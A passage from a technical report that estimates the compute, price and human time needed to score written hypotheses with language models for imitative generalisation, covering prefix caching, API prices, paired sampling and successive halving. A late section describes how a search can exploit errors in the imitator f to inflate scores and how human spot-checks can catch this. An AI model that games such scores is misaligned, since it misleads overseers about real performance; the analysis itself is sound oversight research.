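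The same program can also be compiled in one sense and interpreted in another. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) that runs programs written in the programming language C. Software first compiles the C program into simple instructions of 22 kinds. The network then interprets these instructions, carrying out one per forward pass, and its weights never change. As long as the program fits into the network's fixed-size memory, each step takes the same amount of computation however long the program is, which isn't true of an ordinary language model with its instructions in the prompt. According to the project page for *Loom*, the network's results are also exact, while a language model following a prompt is probabilistic.

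Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, prove that small transformers can work in both ways. In what they call the task-specific mode, they construct the weights for one calculation. In the prompt-programmable mode, a single set of fixed weights carries out any algorithm from a broad class when the prompt describes it. The proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but not how reliably a trained language model would follow a page of instructions in English.

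### What the reader already knows

Barnes imagines a blind person labelling photographs of dogs from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to go through the image pixel by pixel, with calculations for finding edges and other simple features, before they could mention ears or tails. She expects the instructions would be extremely long and the task very hard.

A simple edge detector multiplies each pixel and its eight neighbours by fixed numbers and adds up the results, which takes 17 operations per pixel. For a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, that is about 680,000 operations. Working by hand at one operation per second, the labeller would need almost eight days without a break to map one kind of edge.

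Memorising the instructions would hardly help, because almost all of this work depends on the photograph, and partial evaluation can only remove work that depends on Z alone. A trained network also does similar arithmetic for every photograph, but on hardware that does billions of operations per second. The labeller's main problem is that people are very slow at arithmetic, and compiling the text wouldn't change that.

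Barnes's idea of replacing the text with an annotated neural network would help here. The network would do the pixel arithmetic, and the person would use its outputs to decide on a breed, guided by notes such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The text would be much shorter, but the notes could be wrong. Labelling the snow detector as a husky detector would fit D just as well. Barnes hopes people would notice how the parts connect. If a high enough snow reading set off the "husky detector" without any contribution from the ears, tail or coat, they could reject the note as implausible.

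A short description such as "looks quite like a wolf" is enough for a sighted reader because they have already learned what wolves look like and can recognise one without conscious effort. That knowledge took years to acquire, and none of it is in the text. If the labellers had never seen a dog, Barnes thinks the task would still be fairly straightforward in theory but trickier in practice. The instructions would presumably also have to be longer.

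In a real example, Anderson studied three geometry students whose textbook explained how to write a proof in about half a page, listing the types of reason a student could give for each step. The explanation relied on students already knowing how to check whether a rule implies a statement, but none of the three had fully mastered this. Two of them thought it was enough for the rule's conclusion to match the statement and didn't check whether its conditions held. All three needed extra instruction, which Anderson describes as supplying more facts in place of the procedure the book had left out.

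The length of the text needed to express a given piece of knowledge depends on the reader. A knowledgeable reader can use a shorter Z, which takes less computation to apply, but then less of the hypothesis is on the page for anyone to check. In an extreme case, Z could be just "label each dog with its breed", given to a language model that knows the breeds. The model would need almost no computation to read this text and would predict D very well with it, but everything of interest would be in the model's weights. Imitative generalisation guards against this by training f to imitate human readers, who couldn't do much with that text if they didn't know the breeds themselves.

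Interpreting and compiling therefore differ by degree. *The magic mix*, an introduction to partial evaluation, attributes a similar idea to the computer scientist Andrei Ershov, whose "mixed computation" does some of the work of interpretation in advance and the rest while the program runs. How compiled a hypothesis is depends on how much of the work is the same for every x, and on how much of that shared work has already been done. It can be done by specialising a procedure to this particular Z, or by teaching the reader the concepts that Z uses. A language model that knows what a wolf looks like but has to process the whole guide to dog breeds again for every photograph has learned some of the concepts but has no procedure specialised to the guide.

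## The cost of scoring one example

Applying a written hypothesis takes more computation than using the same knowledge stored in weights. How much more depends on the length of the text and on whether the model can reuse work from one example to the next. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, the hypothesis text Z is 100,000 tokens long (about 75,000 words, or a shortish novel), and each example x is 500 tokens long. No published source covers this case, so the totals below were calculated for this report by putting these sizes into a standard formula.

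### Counting operations

An operation here is one multiplication or one addition. A dense transformer uses all of its weights for every token, and each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token, or 140 billion for a model with 70 billion weights.

The other large part of the computation is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The model has L layers, and each layer represents a token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. From this list the layer computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. To score how relevant an earlier token is to a new one, the layer multiplies the new token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products. This takes about 2d operations. The layer then weights each earlier token's value by its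 score and adds up the results, which takes another 2d operations per earlier token. Across all the layers, this comes to 4Ld operations for each earlier token, or about 2.6 million for a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses the same two terms to estimate the cost of a token. If the model already has the keys and values of c tokens, processing t more takes

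C(c, t) = 2N·t + 4Ld·(c·t + t²/2).

The t²/2 is there because each new token also attends to the new tokens before it, which on average are half of them.

If the knowledge is in the weights, the model only processes x, so c is 0 and t is 500. If it rereads Z for each example, c is 0 and t is 100,500. If a prefix cache holds the keys and values for Z, c is 100,000 and t is 500. The last row of the table adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning that the model writes before it answers.

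| How the model scores one example | Weights (trillions of operations) | Attention (trillions) | Total (trillions) | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in weights | 70 | 0.3 | 70 | 1 |
| Z reread | 14,070 | 13,239 | 27,309 | 388 |
| Z in a prefix cache | 70 | 131 | 201 | 2.9 |
| Z in a prefix cache, plus reasoning | 350 | 664 | 1,014 | 14 |

Calculating the likelihood takes almost no extra compute. After x, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and log P(y|x,Z) is the sum of the log probabilities of the label's tokens. Labels are usually short, so the table omits them.

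Estimates like these depend a little on conventions. The formula in *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) has the same two parts, but it counts attention between every pair of tokens, including attention to later tokens, which a language model doesn't use. If a program did this unnecessary work, rereading Z would take about 570 times as much compute as having the knowledge in weights, instead of 388 times. The cached figures would hardly change.

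### Shorter and longer hypotheses

Christiano imagined Z as a few pages long. The next table varies the length of Z and keeps everything else the same. Each entry shows how much more compute it takes to score one example with Z than with a model that has the knowledge in its weights and answers without reasoning.

| Length of Z in tokens | Z reread | Z cached | Z cached, plus reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
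| 2,000 (about three pages) | 5.1 | 1.04 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| 100,000 | 388 | 2.9 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,600 | 20 | 98 |

Without reasoning, scoring an example with a cached text Z takes roughly 1 + (length of Z)/53,000 times as many operations as scoring it without the text, because attending to 53,000 earlier tokens takes this model as many operations as applying its weights. A three-page text therefore adds 4% to the computation. If the model rereads Z for each example instead of caching it, the added computation grows faster than the length of Z, because each token of Z also attends to the tokens of Z before it.

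The length of x also matters, but only when Z is reread. With examples of 5,000 tokens instead of 500, rereading the 100,000-token Z takes 40 times as much compute as having the knowledge in weights. With a cache, the ratio barely changes, at 2.8.

These numbers depend on the model's architecture. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so N in the formula is the number of active weights. If the model used a tenth of its weights but had the same layers and width, the gap with a cached Z would rise from 2.9 times to about 19 times, because attention would take as much compute as before and everything else would take less. Other designs reduce the compute needed for attention. *Context Language Models* (2026) analyses a model in which only some layers attend to every earlier token. Each token takes 48.7 billion operations, plus 393,000 for each earlier token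 it attends to. With those figures, using the 100,000-token Z would take 1.8 times as much compute as using knowledge in weights.

### If the model has to reason first

The 14-fold gap is between a reader that writes out its reasoning and a network that answers immediately. If both write 2,000 tokens, the gap is 2.8-fold. The right comparison depends on why the reader needs to reason. If the question itself is hard, a model with the knowledge in its weights may need to reason just as much. But if the reader reasons mostly to find the relevant rules in Z and work out how they apply, that reasoning is interpretation, and compiling could remove it.

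Reasoning also makes the likelihood harder to compute. The model could have written many different chains of reasoning, each leading to a different probability for y. The probability that belongs in the score is the average over all of them:

P(y|x,Z) = Σ P(r|x,Z) P(y|x,Z,r), with the sum running over every possible chain of reasoning r.

A single chain gives a noisy estimate of this. Averaging over ten chains, with Z and x cached, would take about 8,300 trillion operations, 118 times as many as an immediate answer from the weights.

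How much compute the reasoning adds depends on the task. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) reports that reading the prompt takes most of the compute on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with short solutions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models often write thousands of tokens, which takes more compute than reading the prompt.

### How the prefix cache works

When a language model processes a token, it uses only that token and the ones before it. If Z comes first in the prompt, its keys and values are therefore the same whichever example follows. A program can compute them once, store them, and load them for each new x. Unlike a summary of Z, this cache loses no information, so apart from rounding, the model gives the same probabilities as if it had processed the whole text again.

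In terms of partial evaluation, caching does in advance all the processing that depends only on Z. Each token of x still has to attend to every token of Z, so the result isn't fully compiled, and the remaining computation grows with the length of Z. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise finds that this attention dominates the computation when the cached text is much longer than the new text. However, its formula leaves out the computation that uses the weights, which is still about a third of the total in the worked case.

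The first reading of Z takes about 27,100 trillion operations, as many as 135 cached evaluations. Spread over 1,000 examples, it raises the compute gap from 2.9 to 3.2, and over a million examples it hardly matters. It matters more when a search tries many candidates.

### When the cache fails

The cache is useless if x comes before Z, because the keys and values for Z then depend on x and the model has to compute them again for every example. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* recommends putting stable text first and changing text last. An experimenter scoring a hypothesis decides the order, and so can put Z first.

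If someone edits a sentence in Z, the stored keys and values remain valid up to that sentence, but the model has to recompute everything after it. For an edit halfway through the 100,000-token Z, this takes about 16,800 trillion operations, or 62% of a full reading. The second half takes more work than the first because later tokens have more text to attend to. Recomputing only the last 1,000 tokens takes about 1.5% of a full reading. It would therefore make sense to keep the settled parts of a hypothesis at the beginning and the disputed parts at the end.

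*Context Language Models* gives a similar example for an AI agent whose context grows as it works. A turn that only adds text at the end takes 141 trillion operations. If the agent also edits the middle of its context, the turn takes 574 trillion, and an edit at the start raises this to 1,081 trillion. Anthropic's *prompt caching* documentation describes the same effect in its programming tool Claude Code, where a change to the initial instructions makes the model process the entire request again.

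The cache also becomes invalid if the model's weights change, because the weights determine the keys and values. In imitative generalisation, f keeps learning from new human answers during the search, so the cache for Z must be recomputed after every update to f. Updating f rarely, and scoring many examples between updates, would limit this recomputation.

Commercial services add their own restrictions. On its recent models, OpenAI caches only texts of at least 1,024 tokens, and the whole beginning of the prompt has to match. By default the cache lasts at least 30 minutes, and each use extends it. Each cache is stored on a particular machine, and traffic above 15 requests per minute can be sent to machines that don't have it.

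### Storing and loading the cache

A cache saves computation but takes up memory. The model in the worked case splits each query into 64 heads of 128 numbers, and each head attends to the earlier tokens separately. Under grouped-query attention, which many models now use, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Assume that there are 8 sets, with each number taking 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One token then needs

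2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 covers keys and values and the 80 is the number of layers. For 100,000 tokens, this comes to about 33 gigabytes. The weights themselves take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision. If every query head had its own keys and values, the cache would need 262 gigabytes. Sharing them saves memory without reducing the number of operations, since all 64 heads still do their own arithmetic.

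A machine can use a single copy of the cached numbers for every example it scores with the same Z, so the memory doesn't have to grow with the size of D. But the machine has to load those numbers whenever it uses them, which takes time that a count of operations leaves out. This is a particular problem for written reasoning, because the model produces it one token at a time and needs the whole cache for each token.

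*Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation* (Okoshi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to avoid this. It runs the model on sample questions with the long text present, records the results of attention to that text, groups similar results and stores an average for each group. For a new question, the model looks up the closest stored result instead of attending to the text. With 16,000 stored entries, attention was 1.8 times faster than ordinary attention using the same amount of memory.

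One of their tests is quite close to applying a written hypothesis. Its questions are about basketball player trades, which are governed by about 20,000 tokens of rules. A model with 8 billion weights answered 21.2% correctly without the rules and 24.1% with all of them in the prompt. The lookup method scored 25.5% with 4,000 entries, but only 19.4% with either 1,000 or 16,000. Since having the rules in the prompt barely helped, the test can't really show whether the method preserves their content.

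### What AI companies charge

The companies that run the largest models publish prices but not the sizes needed for the formula. The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list and Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of November 2026. The other columns apply those prices to the worked case and leave out the small cost of the answer.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million tokens | One example, Z reread | One example, Z cached | x alone |
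|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 80.4¢ | 4.4¢ | 0.4¢ |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | 20.1¢ | 1.1¢ | 0.1¢ |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 80.4¢ | 2.4¢ | 0.4¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | 40.2¢ | 2.2¢ | 0.2¢ |

Rereading Z costs 201 times as much as sending x alone, because the companies charge the same for each token regardless of how much text comes before it. When Z is cached, the ratio is 11 for three of the models and 6 for Claude Fable 5.2. These ratios are well above the 2.9 in the worked case.

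Storing the text costs extra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for a cache that lasts at least 30 minutes, so storing Z costs $1. Scoring 1,000 examples would then cost about $45, compared with $804 without a cache and $4 for the examples alone. Both companies charge half price for work that can wait, such as scoring a dataset, which leaves the ratios unchanged.

Reasoning affects the comparison more in price than in the count of operations. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, so 2,000 tokens of reasoning add 8 cents, almost twice the price of using the cached Z. If the model with the knowledge in its weights also had to reason, scoring the example would cost 12.4 cents with Z and 8.4 cents without it, a ratio of only about 1.5.

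Cached tokens have become much cheaper relative to new ones. In OpenAI's *Pricing* list from September 2026, a cached token costs 50% of the full price on GPT-4o, 25% on GPT-4.1 and 10% on GPT-5. It costs 5% on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic charges 2.5% on Claude Fable 5.2.

It's unclear how much further this could fall. In the worked case, attending to the cached Z takes only about 0.5% of the operations needed to process it from scratch. But the share is about 5% for examples of 5,000 tokens, and the companies have to set one price for short and long requests. They presumably also need to cover the cost of memory. Prices are also only a rough guide to computation. OpenAI notes that a request can qualify for the cached price without the machine reusing the stored keys and values.

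Putting the same knowledge into weights also has no simple market price. OpenAI charges $3 per million input tokens for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, against $2 for the standard model, but it has closed fine-tuning to new users. The last column of the table therefore gives the price of running the same model without Z, even though a version that has learned Z's contents may not be for sale.

### A human reader

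A person reading at a fairly ordinary 240 words a minute would take about 5.2 hours to read the 75,000 words of Z. An example of 500 tokens is about 375 words and would take just over a minute and a half. Someone who reread all of Z for each example would spend about 200 times as long reading as someone who read only the example. Over 1,000 examples, the rereading would take more than 5,200 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time work.

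In practice, people remember most of what they read and look up the rest. Someone who read the text once and then spent five minutes on each of 1,000 examples would need about 88 hours, almost all of it for the examples.

Someone who knows Z by heart still has to do much of the work of scoring an example. Suppose Z contains the rule that governing parties tend to lose votes after a year of falling wages, unless they have only just taken office, and the example x is a question about whether a certain government will be re-elected. The reader has to recognise that the rule is relevant, check what happened to wages, find out when the government took office, and decide whether, say, four months in office counts as "only just". If Z also contains a rule that governments gain support during a war, and there is a war, the reader has to weigh the two rules against each other. Finally, they have to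 turn the result into a probability. The reader can't do any of these steps before seeing x, although practice can make some of them faster.

Human memory loses details that a transformer's cache keeps. A reader who has forgotten the exception for new governments will give the wrong probability without noticing. But people handle edits better. If someone changes a sentence on page 3, a person who knows the rest can read the new sentence and think about what else it affects, without rereading everything from page 3 onwards.

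Barnes's worry about texts too long for people to read therefore applies even if people answer only a sample of the questions, because each new reader would first have to spend five hours reading the current Z.

### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Researchers have made similar comparisons between in-context learning, where a language model learns from examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning, where further training adjusts its weights for a task. The prompts contain worked examples instead of a hypothesis, but the number of operations depends only on the number of tokens.

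*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) is a well-known early comparison. They fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-weight model, by training a small number of extra values that rescale its internal signals. They compared it with GPT-3, a 175-billion-weight model given 41 worked examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned model used 1.1 trillion operations per question, while GPT-3 used 1,400 trillion. The fine-tuned model was also more accurate, at 72.4% against 66.6%, on tasks it hadn't been trained on before fine-tuning.

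That is a gap of about 1,270 times, but most of it doesn't come from rereading a text in the sense that matters for Z. It is the product of three factors:

- GPT-3 processed 4,121 tokens per question, because of the examples, and the fine-tuned model processed 103. This accounts for a factor of 40.
- GPT-3 had about 16 times as many weights.
- T0 has two halves and sends each token through only one of them, so it needs about N operations per token instead of 2N. This accounts for a factor of 2.

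The repeated prompt alone therefore accounts for a 40-fold gap. Liu and colleagues also tested T5+LM, the language model from which T0 was made, which has the same size and design as T0. With the examples in its prompt, T5+LM needed 45 trillion operations, about 40 times as many as the fine-tuned T0. Liu and colleagues estimated that caching the examples would cut the number of operations by a factor of about 41. GPT-3 would then still have needed about 32 times as many operations as the fine-tuned model, purely because of its size and design.

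Their prompt was short enough that they could leave attention out of their calculation, but they did note how much memory caching needs. It needed much more before models shared keys and values between heads. For GPT-3, they calculated that caching 32 examples of 512 tokens each would take over 144 gigabytes at 32 bits per number. That is more than four times the memory in the worked case, for about a sixth as many tokens.

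Differences in model size have remained a large part of such comparisons. *MELABenchv1* (2025) tested models on tasks in Maltese and found that small fine-tuned models needed far fewer operations than large prompted ones, even when the prompts contained instructions but no examples. The worked case leaves out this difference by assuming that the model with the knowledge in its weights is as large as the one that reads Z. If a model a tenth of the size could learn everything useful in Z, the gap in computation would be roughly ten times larger, at about 29 with a cache. But a smaller model would save computation even if there were no text to read, so it's better to count this saving separately.

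*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) keeps the model the same in its comparison. It reports the resources used to answer 64 school mathematics questions with Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights. Each answer is 128 tokens long.

| Prompt | Prompt tokens | Operations per question (trillions) | Cache memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 69 | 3.18 | 25 |
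| Eight worked examples, reread | 1,602 | 29.35 | 216 |
| Eight worked examples, cached | 1,602 | 3.34 | 216 |

Rereading the examples multiplies the compute per question by 9.2 without a cache but adds only 5% with one. The formula predicts almost exactly this 5% increase for a cached prompt of this length. For longer prompts, *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) estimates that rereading multiplies the compute per question by 10 with about 1,000 tokens of examples and by 269 with about 16,000.

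*Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* also proposes replacing the examples with small adjustments inside the model, so that each question takes only as much computation as it would without examples. Working out the adjustments takes about 939 trillion operations. They save that many operations after about 36 questions compared with rereading the examples, but only after about 5,900 compared with caching the prompt, because a cached prompt adds only 0.16 trillion operations to each question.

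## The cost of scoring many candidate hypotheses

A search multiplies the cost of scoring one example by the number of examples, and then by the number of candidates. If it scores K candidates on n examples each and caches every candidate after reading it once, the total is

K × (one reading of Z + n × one cached evaluation).

In the worked case, one reading takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, and one cached evaluation takes about 2.0 × 10¹⁴. Scoring 1,000 candidates on 10,000 examples each therefore takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations, of which the readings make up about 1%.

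Suppose D contains a million examples. Training a network of the same size directly on D takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 2.1 × 10²⁰ for one pass. The search takes almost ten times as many operations, even though it uses only 1% of the examples. Scoring all 1,000 candidates on all of D would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 960 times as many as the training pass.

Most of this gap comes from the number of candidates rather than the length of Z. Training on one example takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, slightly more than a cached evaluation, so scoring one candidate on all of D takes about as many operations as one training pass. Even with a three-page Z instead of a 100,000-token one, scoring 1,000 candidates on 10,000 examples each would take 3.5 times as many operations as the training pass.

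If the network needs five passes, the search's 2 × 10²¹ operations would be only about twice as many as training takes. But the number of candidates is much more uncertain, and could easily be 100 or 100,000, because nobody has run such a search at this scale.

### Why training needs fewer passes

Suppose someone rewrites a paragraph of Z and the average log likelihood falls from −0.50 to −0.52. The score is a single number, so it shows that the rewrite made the text worse, but not which sentence caused the drop or what to write instead.

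Training gets much more information from each example. After the forward pass, backpropagation works back through the layers to find how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the log likelihood of the correct label. These slopes together make up the gradient. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* breaks down the six operations per weight for each token: two for the forward pass, two to find the slope for the weight itself, and two to find the slopes for the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs. Training therefore gets 70 billion slopes for three times the computation of a forward pass, and can adjust every weight at once. Finding the slopes by changing one weight at a time and rescoring would take 70 billion extra forward passes.

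Changing all the weights slightly in a random direction and checking whether the score improves also uses only scores, but takes less computation. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, analysed this method for convex problems, which are bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. With p adjustable numbers, it converges up to √p times more slowly than methods that use gradients. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, reaching the same accuracy can take about p times as many steps. They also proved that no method limited to such scores can do much better in general.

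Language models are much easier to improve this way after their main training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) adapted a model with 13 billion weights to 11 tasks using scores alone. On 7 of the tasks, the result came within 1% of gradient training or beat it. The method took 20,000 steps per task, compared with 625 for gradient training, which is 32 times as many rather than billions of times as many. Each step was also faster, and for a model with 30 billion weights the method used half as many hours of processor time as gradient training. They argue that after the main training, progress depends on a fairly small number of directions that matter, not on the number of weights.

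*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tuned models with billions of weights by trying only 30 random variations at a time. Training from scratch seems to need far more. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) tried up to 1,048,576 variations per step and concluded that large numbers are necessary. Its language model did slightly better than one trained with gradients, but the two networks had different designs, so the improvement may not be due to the training method.

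These results suggest that a search over texts could also work with few candidates if it starts from a good text and a knowledgeable writer proposes the changes. But the scores add little information. Learning which of two texts scored higher provides at most one bit, so 1,000 comparisons provide at most 1,000 bits. English contains very roughly one bit per letter, so the 75,000 words of Z contain several hundred thousand bits. Nearly all the content would have to come from whoever writes the candidates. A writer who studies the examples that the current text gets wrong could add much more information from D than the scores do.

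### How many examples each candidate needs

A search doesn't have to score every candidate on all of D. How large a sample it needs depends on how close the candidates are. Let δ be the average difference between two candidates' log likelihoods per example, and σ the standard deviation of that difference, which measures how much it varies from one example to the next. With n examples, the standard error of the average (how far it typically falls from the true value) is σ/√n. For the difference to be two standard errors, the search needs

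n = (2σ/δ)².

If δ is 0.01 nats and σ is 1, this comes to 40,000 examples. With 10,000, the difference is only one standard error, and the better text scores better about 84% of the time, compared with 98% for 40,000. Halving δ quadruples the number of examples needed.

The formula assumes that both texts are scored on the same examples. Some examples are hard whichever text the reader uses, and pairing the scores by example cancels out much of this variation in difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons for tests of language models. When two sets of scores vary equally, pairing removes a share of the variance equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.

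The log likelihoods of two versions of one text should be much more highly correlated than this. If each has a standard deviation of 2 and their correlation is 0.875, their difference has a standard deviation of 1, and 40,000 shared examples are enough. If each version were scored on its own random examples, each would need 320,000.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison can only detect differences of at least about 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because a model can give a different answer each time. Using the probability of the correct label directly, as f does, avoids this noise when the model answers immediately.

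If the model reasons before answering, the score becomes noisy again because it depends on which chains of reasoning are sampled. With a million examples to choose from, spending extra evaluations on new examples reduces both this noise and the noise from the choice of examples, while sampling more chains for the same example reduces only the first. Each example still needs several chains, though, because the logarithm of a noisy probability estimate is too low on average, and adding examples doesn't correct that bias.

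Sampling also interferes with the prior. To estimate the sum over a million examples from 40,000 of them, the search has to multiply by 25, which also multiplies the error. With σ at 1, the difference between two estimated sums has a standard error of about 5,000 nats. The human preference for the wolf rule over the snow rule was worth 6.9 nats. That preference could still decide between those two rules, since they would tie exactly on any sample. But if two texts differ even slightly in their predictions, sampling error easily outweighs the prior. For the prior to count properly, the search would have to score the last few candidates on all of D. For two finalists, this takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or almost two training passes.

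### Dropping weak candidates early

Most candidates are probably bad enough to reject after scoring them on a small sample of examples. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) compares choosing among prompts to choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. Scoring a prompt on one random example is like playing one machine once, and the aim is to find the best machine in as few plays as possible.

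Successive halving is a simple way to choose among many candidate hypotheses with a fixed scoring budget. It divides the budget equally among rounds. In each round it scores all the remaining candidates on the same number of new examples, then drops the worse half. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) extended the analysis to problems where the scores aren't random samples.

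With 1,000 candidates, this takes ten rounds. If the budget is ten million evaluations, as in the original search, each round gets a million. The first round scores every candidate on 1,000 examples, the second scores 500 candidates on 2,000 more, and the last scores two candidates on 500,000 more. By the end, both finalists have been scored on nearly all of D. The table assumes that the model rereads each surviving text in every round, because storing 1,000 caches of 33 gigabytes each would be impractical.

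| Plan for 1,000 candidates | Examples per candidate | Operations | Compared with one training pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score all of them on D | 1,000,000 | 2.0 × 10²³ | 960 times |
| Score all of them on a large sample | 40,000 | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 38 times |
| Score all of them on a small sample | 10,000 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 9.7 times |
| Successive halving, ten million evaluations | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 9.8 times |
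| Successive halving, one million evaluations | 100 to 100,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 times |

The last plan takes hardly more compute than training, but its first round is imprecise. With 100 examples and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.1 nats. A text that is 0.3 nats better than a rival will almost certainly beat it, but one that is 0.01 nats better will win only 54% of the time. The first round can therefore find one of the better texts, but it can't reliably pick the best of many similar ones.

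*Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) describes successive halving as near-optimal for a fixed budget when all candidates' scores are equally noisy. The scores of candidate texts may not be equally noisy. A text that leads readers to make very confident predictions will have a more variable log likelihood than a cautious one, because its few mistakes lower the log likelihood so much.

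Racing is a more flexible alternative that goes back to at least 1994. It scores candidates on one block of examples after another and drops a candidate as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. In *CAPO*, Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) used racing to choose among prompts. After each block, they ran paired statistical tests and dropped any prompt that was significantly worse than enough of the others. They accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm in each test, but a good prompt would have to lose several tests by bad luck before they dropped it.

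Racing saved 44% of evaluations on average, but it didn't produce better final prompts. With the full budget, accuracy was slightly higher without racing on both datasets tested (89.2% against 88.8%, and 75.0% against 73.7%), although these differences are within the normal variation between runs. Racing mainly helped find fairly good prompts sooner. Only 300 examples were available for scoring, and the statistical test needs blocks of at least about 30 to work properly, which limited how early scoring could stop. With a million examples, the savings could be much larger.

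Both methods must read each candidate at least once. Reading 1,000 candidates takes 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 13% of a training pass. Reading 100,000 would take as many operations as 13 training passes, before scoring any examples.

### Paying for human judgements

If people did the scoring instead of the model, scoring 1,000 candidates on 10,000 examples each would take ten million judgements. At five minutes each, that is about 400 years of full-time work, not counting the time to read the texts. This is why imitative generalisation leaves most of the judgements to f.

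Suppose people give 10,000 judgements in total. Making the judgements takes about 830 hours, and the additional reading time depends on how the judgements are spread over the texts. If one person reads each of the 1,000 candidates and gives ten judgements on it, the reading takes 5,200 hours. If one person reads each of only 100 candidates and gives 100 judgements on it, the reading takes 520 hours. The second plan saves 4,680 hours, but f then has to predict how people would use the 900 texts that nobody has read.

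Training f also takes computation, since it has to learn to apply Z. If f processed the whole text separately for every judgement, training it on 10,000 judgements would take about 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations, almost four times as many as the direct training pass over a million examples. With 100 judgements on the same text, a program can run Z forwards and backwards once for the whole group, which reduces the total to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 7% of the direct training pass. Barnes also suggests that the networks that imitate people's judgements should share weights, so they wouldn't have to learn everything separately.

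Christiano's suggestion that f need only be accurate near the current Z could reduce the number of human judgements. A person who already knows the current text only has to read the changes, and f only has to learn what those changes do. But this limits the search to small steps, so it doesn't suit successive halving over 1,000 very different texts. Small steps can also take more examples to evaluate. If an edit matters for half as many examples, its average effect and the variance of the difference both halve, so by the formula above it takes twice as many examples to detect the edit.

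The search also has to stop regularly to collect new judgements and retrain f. Retraining makes the caches useless. Scores from the old f also can't be compared with scores from the new one, so the search has to rescore the current best text before comparing it with anything new.

### Errors that a search can exploit

Although f learns to imitate people, the search picks the text for which f gives the correct labels the highest probability. If f is wrong about how people would use some texts, the search will favour those where f's errors happen to raise that probability.

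This can add up even if f is right on average. Suppose the candidates' true average log likelihoods have a standard deviation of 0.04 nats, and f's errors about them have a standard deviation of 0.03. If both are normally distributed and independent, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 1,000 scores will be about 0.16 nats above the average, of which about 0.10 is real and 0.06 is f's error. Scoring more examples doesn't reduce this error, because f makes the same error about the text however many examples the search uses. Sampling noise also inflates the winner's score, but scoring the winner on fresh examples corrects for that.

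Errors could be much larger if f is built from a language model that knows dog breeds, because it might use that knowledge even when Z is only "label each dog with its breed". A person who had to guess would give each of 200 breeds a probability of 0.005. If f gave the correct breed 0.9 instead, this useless text would gain 5.2 nats per example. Barnes acknowledges that if the models can't imitate people well enough, the results will depend partly on the models' own abilities.

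People can catch many of these errors by reading the winning text, judging a random sample of examples, and comparing their probabilities for the correct labels with f's. If the difference in log likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.2, 400 judgements can detect an average error of 0.02 nats, enough to notice the 0.06 above. This would take about 39 hours, including the reading. The people running the search could then add these judgements to f's training data and continue.

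Rare errors are harder to find this way. Suppose that on one example in 10,000, f gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, where people using the text would give it 0.0001. A random sample of 400 has a 96% chance of containing no such example. But a million examples would contain about 100 of them, each adding 9.1 nats to the score. The total of 910 nats is over 100 times the human preference for the wolf rule. It would be better to choose some of the examples to check deliberately, starting with those where f's probability for the correct label rose most after the edit. If the edit had really improved the text, the probabilities people gave the correct labels on those examples would rise too.

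## What existing systems pay to score readable hypotheses

There is little sign that anyone has run imitative generalisation on the scale Christiano had in mind, but several systems write many short hypotheses, test how well each predicts some data, and keep the best. Most come from interpretability, which studies what the parts of a neural network do, or from attempts to write better prompts. The hypotheses range from a few words to about a page, and a language model does nearly all the reading.

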